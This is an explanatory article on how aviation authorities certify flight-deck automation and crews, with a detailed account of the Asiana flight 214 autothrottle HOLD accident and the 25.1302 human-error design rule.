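# Certifying Flight Crews and Their Automation Together, from Autopilots to Machine Learning

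## How aviation judges a crew and its automation

Aircraft certification is an authority's finding that an aircraft design meets the applicable safety rules. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. A modern airliner flies under automatic control for most of a typical trip, while two pilots set up the automation, watch it, and take over if it does something wrong. The safety of the flight depends on the pilots and the automation together, but the authorities mostly assess them separately.

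### Who approves what

To certify a new aircraft type, the authority first consults the manufacturer and then fixes the certification basis, meaning the relevant regulations plus any special conditions, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The manufacturer proposes its means of compliance, such as analyses, simulator tests and flight tests, to show that the design meets each rule. If the manufacturer shows this, it receives a type certificate, which approves the design. The airline that buys the aircraft needs its own approval as an operator, which covers its procedures and training programme. Each pilot needs a licence and a qualification on the type.

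EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* (2008) and the flight-deck paragraphs that follow it, part of the European specifications for large aeroplanes, set requirements for equipment and explicitly exclude crew training, qualification and licensing. An applicant may assume a qualified crew that has trained on the equipment. Separate documents cover what crews do, such as the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which describes how they should use automated systems and monitor the flight path. The FAA wrote it for airlines and training centres, and mentions manufacturers only as readers who might also find it helpful.

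EASA makes this split because design, training and procedures each remove some of the risk, and relying on only one of them works badly. The agency concedes that authorities have in the past accepted design features they knew contributed to crew error, expecting training or procedures to compensate, and that this was often the wrong approach. But it also does not expect design to prevent every error. If a pilot misunderstands a controller's clearance, for example, EASA does not think every aircraft must therefore carry new equipment to prevent that mistake.

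Because the design and the crew are approved separately, someone has to coordinate the two approvals. A manufacturer may seek approval of a design before any authority has accepted a training programme for it. In that case, EASA asks the manufacturer to document any novel or complex features and any design assumptions that might affect training time or crew procedures, and expects it to coordinate these with the body that approves operations. The engineers' assumptions about pilots therefore reach the training side in writing. Pilots fly the simulator and flight tests that support certification, but the authority uses the results to judge the design, assuming a trained crew, while proficiency checks test individual pilots on aircraft that are already certified. None of these approvals produces a figure for how well ordinary crews and the finished automation perform together.

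### The two pilots and the automated systems

The autopilot moves the flight controls to hold a heading, an altitude or a path. The autothrottle, which some manufacturers call autothrust, sets engine power to hold a speed or a level of thrust. The flight management system is a computer that combines inputs from other systems to help the pilot control the aircraft's lateral and vertical path. Crews typically enter the route into it before departure and let the autopilot and autothrottle follow its guidance.

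At any time, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. According to the FAA, the pilot flying controls the aircraft whether the automation is on or off, so engaging the autopilot does not shift any responsibility to the machine.

The second role was usually called "pilot not flying", which did not describe the pilot's task, until the FAA began to favour "pilot monitoring" in 2003. The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ACT ARC), a forum that advises the FAA on airline training, points to a long list of accidents and incidents in which US investigators found inadequate monitoring to be a factor. It singles out Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as examples of every category of monitoring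 deficiency. This record matters because any argument that the crew will catch a problem depends on the pilot monitoring.

The automation's mode is much of what pilots have to monitor. A mode is a state that determines what the automation controls and how it responds to an input. In one vertical mode, the autopilot holds the present altitude. In another, it climbs at the rate the pilot has set. In a third, it pitches the nose up or down to keep a chosen speed, so the rate of climb depends on engine power. Some mode changes follow a button press, while others happen automatically, as when a climbing aircraft reaches the selected altitude and the autopilot switches to holding it. The same crew action can therefore have different effects at different times.

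Short text labels on the pilots' displays show which modes are active. Many airlines have their crews read mode changes aloud, but the FAA reports that, in some operators' experience, this works well only until workload increases and crews start dropping the callouts. The callouts would be most useful at roughly that point. ACT ARC considers callouts less important than both pilots understanding what the current mode will do and being able to anticipate the next one.

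### Automation surprise

An automation surprise happens when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Suppose a pilot selects an altitude, sees the autopilot begin to level off, and then adjusts another setting that happens to cancel the levelling-off. The aircraft keeps climbing, and the pilot finds out from the altimeter or from air traffic control.

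The term comes from human-factors research, but EASA describes the same thing in its own words. EASA writes that some automated equipment has proved in service to be too complex, or to depend on mode transitions that crews neither understand well nor expect, and that such designs have contributed to accidents. The Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore (CAAS) says that confusion over modes often leads crews to mismanage the aircraft's energy, meaning its combination of speed and height, or lets the aircraft stray from its intended path.

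In the example of the cancelled levelling-off, every component did what its designers intended. Automation surprise is therefore hard to fit into the rest of the safety assessment, which developed around component failures.

### Failure conditions and their probability limits

The system safety assessment shows that the more severe a failure condition is, the less likely it is. A failure condition is the effect that one or more failures or errors have on the aircraft and its occupants. Both authorities sort failure conditions into the same classes, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the limits below as average probabilities per flight hour.

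| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the flight crew | Limit, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | Slight increase in workload | 10⁻³ (reference only) |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | Physical discomfort or a significant increase in workload | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins | Distress or workload so great that nobody can rely on the crew to perform accurately or completely | 10⁻⁷ |
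| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 60,000 hours, would accumulate 60 million flight hours. Over that time, a major failure condition exactly at its limit would occur about 600 times, a hazardous one 6 times, and a catastrophic one 0.06 times. Regulators call the last category "extremely improbable", meaning that the event is not expected during the whole operational life of the type.

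The one-in-a-billion figure has a rather homely origin. In the 1960s, when British regulators were working out a standard for Concorde, they put the rate of serious accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. A new design should therefore have a systems-related accident no more than once in 10 million hours. Checking that total directly would have meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, so they assumed that a design has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and shared the allowance out equally:

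10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

EASA calls the assumption of a hundred conditions arbitrary. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft safety in service has remained acceptable, and it warns against reading them as accident-rate goals. Meeting the number is also not enough for approval. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, and an applicant cannot rely on a calculated value of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the event can happen.

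Designers usually reach such small numbers by ensuring that several things must go wrong at once to cause a catastrophe. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden failure is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a second failure, at a rate of one per million flight hours, would then bring the aircraft down. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion per flight hour. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so much of the assessment involves looking for common causes.

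This scheme already accounts for the crew, in the third column of the table. To classify a failure as major or hazardous, an engineer has to judge how much extra work it gives the pilots and whether they can still do their jobs.

### Development assurance levels

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break at random, but not design mistakes. Engineers can find mistakes in a simple system by testing everything it can do. Both authorities accept that engineers may be unable to list all the states a complex system can get into, let alone test them.

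The substitute is development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the requirements, design and implementation. Each function, and each item of hardware or software that carries it out, gets a development assurance level from A, the strictest, to E. Level A applies to catastrophic failure conditions, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor, and E to those with no safety effect. A design with independent items can sometimes justify lower levels for some of them. Under the FAA's *AC 20-174* (2011), the applicant proposes the levels and justifies them in its certification plan. The methods come from industry documents, chiefly SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) for whole aircraft and systems, and the DO-178 standard for software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) accepts DO-178 as one way,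 but not the only way, to comply.

Level A software has no failure rate, so its level does not mean that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote DO-178C, the current edition of the software standard, under which developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Software does not corrode or suffer fatigue, and if it fails in certain circumstances, it will fail every time exactly those circumstances recur. Daniels and Tudor's simplest illustration is a program with a 16-bit counter and no protection against overflow. It runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, so a record of 65,535 runs without failure would have been no use for predicting the next one.

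Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood hold that software failures are random for practical purposes, and that statistics therefore apply, because nobody knows when a program will meet the input that makes it fail. Daniels and Tudor report this view and reject it, but IEC 61508, a safety standard used widely outside aviation, accepts statistical methods of this kind. The dispute matters less for the most critical aircraft software, because the statistical test would take too long to be practical. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure (−ln 0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁹). A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about a thousand years to reach that total, and the software could not change in the meantime.

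So authorities accept evidence about how the software was developed instead of a measurement of how often it fails. When EASA consulted on changes to its system-safety guidance, Airbus objected to treating an assurance level as a safety objective. EASA replied that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process. The "10⁻⁹" in a safety case therefore combines a calculation about hardware with a judgement about how disciplined the engineering was.

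### Where the pilot enters the safety case

All of that evidence is about the machine. An applicant may base a safety case on it alone, arguing that the automation's failures stay within the limits whatever the pilots do. Or the applicant may rely partly on a pilot to notice the fault and correct it, which regulators call taking credit for crew action.

The safety requirements for a fault can depend heavily on whether the applicant counts on the crew to respond. Suppose a fault would destroy the aircraft if nobody reacted, but an alert crew could handle it with only a burst of extra work. If the applicant classes it as catastrophic, it may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. If the applicant counts on the crew and persuades the authority that the effect is major, the limit becomes once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often,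 and the ban on single failures no longer applies.

The lighter classification is safe only if real pilots react correctly and in time. A development assurance level cannot show that they will, because it grades the work of engineers, and the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew error. Evidence about pilots has to come from past service, simulator trials or the opinion of specialists. How much of it is enough has long been a problem for autopilots and now arises for machine learning, where EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* already has a category for "human-AI teaming".

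## Asiana flight 214 and the autothrottle that did not wake up

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not certify aircraft, found that the plane had become far too slow while its pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling its speed. Roger Cox, who investigated the crew's operation of the flight for the NTSB, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation "worked exactly as designed".

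### How the autothrottle came to be in HOLD

Both pilots were new to their roles. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), the pilot flying was a captain with 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 of them were on airline flights in the 777, under instruction. The pilot monitoring had 3,208 hours in the 777 but was supervising a trainee for the first time. A relief first officer observed from behind them. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot flying had used that beam on every earlier approach in this stage of training.

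NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) traces the trouble to a point about 14 nautical miles from the airport, where a controller told the crew to keep 180 knots until 5 miles out. The autopilot was in flight level change mode, in which it controls speed by pitching the nose up or down. When the pilot flying selected the lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, and the descent became much shallower. The pilot flying then selected a fixed rate of descent, but it was too low to bring the aircraft back to the normal path. At 5 miles the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA tried the approach from that position in a simulator and could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's descent rate limits.

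James Albright, a pilot who has published long extracts from the NTSB's full report, reproduces the recorder data for what came next:

1. The pilot flying set 3,000 feet in the altitude selector. This was the height to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already well below it.
2. At 84 seconds before impact, the pilot flying selected flight level change again, hoping to descend faster. In this mode the automation heads for the selected altitude, which was now above the aircraft. The autothrottle began to add power and the nose came up.
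3. About three seconds later, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back against the autothrottle.
4. The levers reached idle 77 seconds before impact, and the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD.
5. The pilot flying set a target speed of 137 knots. The autothrottle was no longer doing anything to maintain it.

In HOLD, the autothrottle cuts power to the motors that move the thrust levers, and the levers stay wherever the pilot leaves them. Cox explains that Boeing wanted this because pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly, whereas on the 777 they can just move the levers. HOLD is also a normal part of a descent in flight level change mode. The engines idle and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the autothrottle does not need to move the levers. Flight 214 had been in HOLD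 earlier in the same descent without difficulty.

The second time, unlike the first, the autopilot was off. In flight level change mode, the autopilot controls speed and the autothrottle supplies the thrust needed to climb or descend. The pilot flying had disconnected the autopilot and overridden the autothrottle within a few seconds, so controlling speed was left entirely to the pilot.

The pilots could have ended HOLD by choosing another mode, switching off the autothrottle's arming switches or pushing the thrust beyond its limit. HOLD would also have ended if the plane had reached the selected altitude, but that altitude was above them and they were descending. The only other way to end it was to have the autopilot and both flight directors off at the same time. A flight director draws bars on a pilot's display to show the pitch and bank to fly, and each pilot has a separate switch for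 it.

The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident, through a step with no obvious connection to engine thrust. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors, which display guidance bars, then turning the pilot monitoring's back on. On flight 214, the recorder shows that the pilot monitoring's switch never went off. According to the NTSB, if both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have gone into its speed mode and held 137 knots.

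### The wake-up function and its exception

The 777 also has a feature, which pilots call "wake-up", that engages the autothrottle if speed decays and nobody has engaged it. According to Cox, with landing flaps set, it triggers when speed is 8 knots below the reference landing speed for one second. The reference speed that day was 132 knots, so an autothrottle that was not already engaged should have engaged at 124 knots and brought the aircraft back to 137. But the feature does not operate in HOLD. An FAA manager later told the NTSB's hearing that the autothrottle could not wake up because it "was already awake", meaning that it was already engaged.

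The recorder data show how much this exception mattered. The last column gives the colors of the reference lights, a row of four beside the runway. Two white and two red mean the aircraft is on the correct path, and more than two reds mean it is too low.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Against the 137-knot target | Indications to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1,000 | 151 | +14 | Four white lights |
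| 35 | 500 | 137 | 0 | Three white, one red |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | −7 | One white, three red |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | −15 | Four red |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | −23 | Caution chime and light |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | −34 | Control column shaking to warn of a stall |

The speed was already below the wake-up threshold 19 seconds before impact, but the pilot monitoring didn't push the thrust levers forward until about 7 seconds before impact. The NTSB's tests showed that the plane would probably have cleared the ground if the crew had begun a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away) 11 seconds before impact. So a wake-up function that worked in HOLD would probably have added power in time, although nobody can be certain how the pilots would have handled the sudden thrust.

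The row for 500 feet explains some of the crew's confidence. Asiana's procedures required the crew to check at that height that the approach was stable, and by coincidence the aircraft was exactly on speed and only slightly high. However, it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path, and the engines were at idle. Either fact required a go-around. The pilots carried on, as most crews do. The NTSB cites industry statistics showing that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing.

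### What the displays showed and what the pilots believed

The 777 did indicate the mode change. The word HOLD appeared in green at the top of both pilots' main displays, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. The NTSB called this unsurprising, since earlier research had found that pilots often miss mode changes, particularly ones they do not expect. The pilot flying had not called out the selection of flight level change, and the pilot monitoring was probably busy with the flaps at the time.

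The pilots had other clues. The speed display showed the airspeed falling towards the coloured bands that mark the minimum, and the thrust levers were at idle. Albright doubts that the pilot flying had a hand on the levers, and thinks the HOLD label is easy to miss among everything else on the display. Cox reports that none of the three pilots could remember afterwards where the levers had been.

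The pilot flying told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again after a pilot moved the levers and let go. The pilot flying had flown the Airbus A320 for several years before moving to the 777, and also expected the autothrottle to apply full power at minimum speed, much as a protection on the A320 does. When asked about confidence in this understanding, the pilot admitted to needing more study.

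This belief affected how the pilot flying interpreted everything else. Near 200 feet the pilot monitoring said "it's low". According to Lacagnina, the pilot flying apparently thought this referred to the flight path and pulled the nose up, which slowed the plane further. The pilot flying had been thinking that four red lights would mean failing the flight. The pilot monitoring saw 120 knots at about 200 feet and suspected that the autothrottle was not working, but did not push the levers forward for roughly another 11 seconds. The NTSB attributes the delay to surprise, poor communication and confusion about roles. One captain was flying while another was both instructing and monitoring.

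Other pilots at Asiana shared the misunderstanding. Investigators described a similar sequence of inputs to several of the airline's 777 instructors. One predicted that the autothrottle would stay in its speed mode, another did not know, and two gave the right answer. When asked when low-speed protection was unavailable, one instructor answered correctly but had learned this only after the crash. A contractor who had taught Asiana crews in the simulator since 2006 learned this only when Boeing updated the flight manual in 2012.

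The training had gaps. Asiana's chief 777 pilot said the information was in the manual but not in the airline's training curriculum. Cox found the manual unclear, and found that the simulator exercise on wake-up did not show the situation in which the autothrottle fails to wake up. One ground instructor had run into the exception three times and warned students about it, including the accident pilot, but described it as an "anomaly".

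### The warning during Boeing 787 certification

Before the accident, the FAA and EASA had come across this logic on the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle design is essentially the same as the 777's. In 2010 an FAA test pilot flying a 787 began a descent in flight level change mode, then had to interrupt it to avoid other traffic. The autothrottle went into HOLD. The pilot saw the speed falling, waited for the autothrottle to add thrust, and eventually added it by hand when the autothrottle did not. The pilot had 500 hours in the 777, according to Robert Sumwalt, then an NTSB board member, in a statement attached to the accident report and reprinted by Albright.

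EASA's pilots noticed the same thing. After six 787 flights in May 2011, the agency wrote that pilots might see the missing wake-up as an "inconsistency", and that inconsistent automation had contributed strongly to past accidents. It suggested that Boeing could make the aircraft safer by removing the exceptions.

EASA also acknowledged that certification did not require a wake-up function, which seems to be the main reason the design could comply. Boeing could have left the function out, so providing one that was unavailable in certain modes broke no rule. HOLD did not count as a failure either, because the autothrottle was working as specified and displaying the correct label. The remaining protection was a pilot who watched the airspeed and moved the levers. EASA's comment about inconsistency concerned how the function would appear to that pilot, an issue that could easily be missed if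 the crew and the machine were evaluated separately.

Boeing responded by putting clearer guidance in the 787's manuals. Sumwalt complained that nothing was done for the 777. He may have overstated this slightly, since the simulator instructor recalled a 2012 manual update, but the accident crew still lacked the information a year later. Boeing kept the autothrottle logic and relied on explaining it to pilots, an approach that EASA concedes in its flight-deck guidance was often wrong in the past.

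### Pilot error or design error

Boeing told the NTSB that the pilots were solely to blame and that the autothrottle had worked properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014). Its submission cited "numerous cues", both visual and tactile, AIN (2014) reported. Boeing's case is strong as far as the crew's actions go. Cox counts 28 seconds from when the speed first dropped below 137 knots to when the pilot monitoring advanced the levers, on a sunny day with the runway in view. Barry Schiff, a former airline captain, told the Los Angeles Times (2013) days after the crash that it was "almost irrelevant" whether the autothrottle had been engaged, since the pilots should never have let the speed get so low.

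Asiana did not deny that its crew had failed to monitor the speed or abandon the landing. According to an Associated Press report carried by KQED, it argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so after it entered HOLD mode. Asiana also pointed out that US and European regulators had warned Boeing. Anthony Keyter, a former Boeing instructor pilot, told The Korea Times (2013) less than two weeks after the accident that some 777 pilots had already discussed the weakness "with grave concern".

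The airline also complained that the low-speed alert came too late to allow a recovery. The recorder data strongly support this. The chime sounded 11 seconds before impact, about the last moment a go-around could have worked, so the crew would have had to react instantly. The NTSB explained that the alert's designers had intended it for cruise, where an aircraft has height to spare and its engines have more time to respond. It recommended that alerts for the approach take height and engine response into account as well as speed.

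The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and delay in going around. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The others were poor communication, the trainee's inadequate preparation for visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue.

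The wording leaves it unclear whether the board faulted the logic itself or just the explanation of it, but its recommendations covered both. NTSB (2014), a letter to the FAA, asked for better 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection. It also asked for a special certification review of how the 777 controls airspeed, which would lead to guidance on making such systems more intuitive. The board separately asked Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often. The airline had encouraged them to use as much automation as possible, and Cox notes that the accident pilots had done as they were taught.

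The two sides were partly answering different questions. Boeing's evidence is about whether these pilots could have prevented this accident, and they clearly could have. But certification has to consider everyone who will fly the type, and for that purpose the FAA test pilot's account is better evidence than that of anyone aboard flight 214. If a professional evaluator with 500 hours on the 777 expected the wake-up to work, a designer can't safely assume that an ordinary captain will know better. This argument is weakened by its reliance on a handful of interviews. The investigation did not estimate what share of 777 pilots understood HOLD, and an airline training head's remark to Sumwalt that the logic was "not well understood at all" is an impression.

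### What research had found about mode awareness

Nadine Sarter, a human-factors researcher at the University of Michigan, testified at the NTSB's hearing that mode error is among the most common errors with automated flight systems. AIN's *NTSB Probes Pilot's Use of Autothrottles in Asiana Crash* (2013) quotes her definition: an action "appropriate for the assumed but not the actual state of the automation". Pilots prevent such errors through mode awareness, which means knowing both what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Pulling the levers to idle fits the definition of mode error. If the autothrottle had been in its speed mode, as the pilot flying supposed, it would have restored the power when needed.

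Sarter had been studying the problem since around 1990 with David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip in a Boeing 737-300, and planted events in it to test whether the pilots could predict the flight management system's behaviour and keep track of its modes. The pilots handled routine tasks well, but the unusual and time-critical events exposed gaps in their knowledge that normal flying had hidden.

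Mode errors and automation surprises still occurred in a newer aircraft, the Airbus A320, when Sarter and Woods tested 18 pilots in a full simulation (*Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, 2000). The A320's more independent automation also created more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when it did something unwanted.

In a later experiment, *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the gaze of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots looked at basic flight instruments far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic changes, and sometimes saw a label without working out what it implied. This weakens a safety argument that relies on the display showing the correct label. These experiments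 used small samples and deliberately awkward scenarios, so they are good evidence that mode awareness fails in trained pilots but poor evidence of how often it fails on ordinary flights.

Accidents led the authorities to study the same problem. In April 1994 an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot had made opposing control inputs. The FAA assembled a team with European regulators, NASA and university advisers, and published its findings as *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The team studied airliners from four manufacturers, including the 777. It drew on accident and incident reports, existing research, and meetings with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' associations.

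The team heard concerns about mode awareness on every aircraft type it examined. Pilots often asked about the automation, "What is it doing now?" The team judged that traditional ways of measuring safety often missed such vulnerabilities because accidents are rare, so it studied incidents and training difficulties instead. This method is good at finding problems but doesn't show how often they occur.

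Seventeen years before the Asiana 214 crash, the team asked the FAA, in one of its 51 recommendations, to require clear guidance in airlines' manuals and training on the conditions under which an autothrottle "will or will not engage". The team also noted that existing design rules dealt with human performance mainly through workload. It wanted authorities to check whether a design would induce errors, an idea that later led to a specific rule on flight decks.

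In 2006 the FAA's aviation rulemaking committee and an industry safety group began a follow-up study. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) delivered the study two months after the San Francisco accident, with 29 findings and 18 recommendations based on safety and operational data. According to Cox's summary of part of the study, automation had contributed significantly to safety for many years, but pilots sometimes relied on it too much and might be reluctant to intervene. The group wanted airline policies to focus on managing the flight path, with pilots responsible for it at all times, rather than on using automated systems.

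The publicity surrounding the accident did not fully correct the misunderstanding about HOLD. In an article published by Informa Markets, Sumwalt describes riding in the cockpit of a United Air Lines 777 four years after the crash. He asked the captain whether the autothrottle would wake up with the thrust at idle in HOLD, and the captain answered incorrectly. One captain's answer cannot establish how common the error was by then, but this captain was an experienced 777 pilot, asked about the aircraft's best-known trap during an ordinary flight.

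## The rule on flight-deck design and human error

Boeing's autothrottle complied with the design rules even though it had surprised an FAA test pilot. A newer rule, CS 25.1302 in Europe and 14 CFR 25.1302 in the United States, deals directly with how equipment behaves from the pilots' point of view. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform the tasks that go with it.

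### Origin and revisions

The FAA's 1996 study of flight decks took more than a decade to lead to a rule on error-prone designs. Until then, an authority that objected to such a design had to rely on general requirements, such as the one that equipment must suit its intended function. The FAA's advisory circular *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (AC 25.1302-1, 2013) acknowledges that manufacturers had little or no guidance on design-related errors. The agency issued policy memos in 1999 and 2003 on reviewing manufacturers' human-factors plans, and a working group of its rulemaking advisory committee recommended a rule.

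EASA adopted the rule in 2007, and the FAA followed on 3 May 2013, two months before the Asiana crash. One aim was to remove differences between US standards and those elsewhere, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the final rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*. Neither version forced manufacturers to redesign aircraft already in service. In Europe, according to EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2023), an amendment applies to applications that manufacturers submit after it takes effect.

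The American text was still the 2013 version in August 2026, according to *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. EASA, by contrast, extended the rule to helicopters in 2021 and restructured the guidance to suit them. It then brought those improvements back into the guidance for large aeroplanes, along with lessons from recent airliner projects, according to its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023). The revision took effect as Amendment 28 in December 2023. Almost all of the new text was guidance. In EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2022-07* (2022), the draft rule took up about a page and the means of compliance more than 40. The next round of changes, in EASA's *NPA 2026-03* (2026), has 20 items, including one on flight crew alerting but none on 25.1302.

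### What the four paragraphs require

Paragraph (a) requires the flight deck to contain the controls and information pilots need for each task. EASA admits that this may seem obvious, but when it reviewed its specifications, it found no explicit requirement for it.

Paragraph (b) covers whether pilots can use the controls and information they are given. Both must be clear and suitably precise. Too little precision makes a task impossible, while too much can make a display hard to read or suggest that the pilot should be more exact than necessary. Pilots must also be able to reach controls and information in a way that suits how urgently, how often and for how long they need them. If safety depends on pilots knowing the effects of their actions, the equipment must make those effects apparent. For example, a crew that needs to know whether a system responded must be shown more than the position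 of the switch.

Paragraph (c) requires system behaviour to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to allow the crew to intervene. The FAA takes this to mean that a qualified crew can know what the system is doing and why, and can tell what it will do in foreseeable circumstances. Pilots don't need to know the underlying code. But an autothrottle that activates automatically in most modes and not in HOLD would be hard to defend on this test, because some Asiana instructors could not predict this behaviour.

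The guidance on paragraph (c) is mostly about modes. The FAA recommends simple designs and clear labels for every mode change, including changes the crew did not command. The action that engages or cancels a mode should not depend on which mode the system is already in. Displays should show pilots what the system is doing, what it is trying to do, and what it is going to do next. The 1996 team heard very similar questions from confused pilots.

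Paragraph (c) does not cover what the authorities call automatic systems, which run with little or no human involvement. Examples are yaw dampers, which suppress the aircraft's side-to-side swinging, and electronic engine controls. Other rules govern these systems. The exclusion makes sense if pilots never have to deal with the system, so it relies heavily on the manufacturer being right about that.

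Paragraph (d) starts from the assumption that good pilots using good equipment will still make errors. "To the extent practicable", equipment must help them manage the errors that one can reasonably expect in service. These include errors that have already happened with similar equipment, and errors that general knowledge of human performance makes likely. A design can comply in several ways:

- It lets pilots detect an error and recover, for example by reviewing a temporary flight plan before they accept it.
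- It makes the effects of an error evident and leaves the aircraft able to continue to a safe landing.
- It discourages the error. Many aircraft have guards over the switches that disconnect the generator drives, because pilots cannot reconnect the drives in flight.
- It blocks the error or its effects, as when a radio rejects an impossible frequency.

EASA's original guidance lists these approaches in a rough order of preference, with detection and recovery first and prevention last. The authorities worry that too many protections could stop pilots from using their judgement in a situation the designers did not foresee. Too many guards around the engine shutdown controls, for instance, might keep a crew from shutting down a burning engine in time. Pilots may also bypass protections that become a nuisance.

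The rule excludes errors of manual flying skill, which other requirements cover, as well as malice, recklessness and acts under threat. It does include some deliberate acts. For example, if pilots ignore a genuine alert because they think it is false, the FAA counts this as an error the design should address, since they may have learned to do so from frequent false alerts.

### Grading a design and choosing the evidence

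To apply the rule, a manufacturer first lists the features pilots interact with and the tasks involved. It then assesses each feature for integration, complexity and novelty. Integration is the extent to which systems that affect the crew's work depend on one another. Complexity means complexity for the pilots, such as a crowded display or a knob whose function changes with the mode. A feature is novel if it uses technology that works in a new way, needs new procedures, gives pilots a new way to interact with a system, or changes their tasks by putting an existing system to a new use.

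The manufacturer and the authority agree on which features need extra scrutiny; there is no scoring formula. A feature that is both novel and complex will usually need more scrutiny than one that is novel but simple. The FAA encourages manufacturers to start these discussions early, before they invest in something the agency might reject.

The evidence can take several forms. A statement of similarity compares the new system with one that an authority has already approved. A design description consists of drawings or text. An analysis might calculate whether pilots can see all the instruments from their seats. In evaluations and tests, people try the equipment, which can be anything from a full-size mock-up to the aircraft itself. A mock-up can show whether pilots between 1.58 and 1.91 metres tall can reach every control, for example, but not whether they understand a mode.

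Evaluations and tests differ mainly in formality. The manufacturer runs an evaluation, often on a prototype and usually without the authority present, and submits a report. A test requires equipment that matches the design awaiting approval, and an official from the authority attends. Manufacturers have traditionally used evaluations to improve a design rather than to prove compliance. An evaluation counts towards approval only if the authority has agreed to give it "certification credit".

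### A new autopilot mode, from intended function to approval

Suppose a manufacturer adds an autopilot mode for descending with the engines at idle. The pilot chooses a waypoint and the height at which to cross it, and the autopilot adjusts the pitch to get there, letting the speed vary within limits. If the wind changes so much that the aircraft can't cross the waypoint at that height within the speed limits, the autopilot leaves the mode and holds the current rate of descent. The mode and the results below are invented, but the steps follow the authorities' guidance.

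The manufacturer has to describe the intended function in enough detail for the authority to judge it. "Saves fuel" would be too vague, just as the FAA will not accept "enhance situation awareness" as a display's purpose without further explanation. The description should cover what the pilots set, what the labels mean, what decisions the pilots should base on them, and any abilities the manufacturer assumes pilots have beyond normal qualifications.

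This mode would get a lot of scrutiny. Pilots set the height with the existing altitude knob, which now has a second function. They have a new task, watching for the mode to drop out. The mode also depends on the flight management system and the autothrottle. The manufacturer would therefore plan several kinds of evidence and set them out in a compliance matrix, part of which might look like this:

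| Requirement | What the manufacturer needs to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Controls and information | Pilots can set the height and see the predicted path | Design description |
| (b) Usability | Pilots can reach the knob and read the new label in sunlight | Statement of similarity for the knob, bench test for the label |
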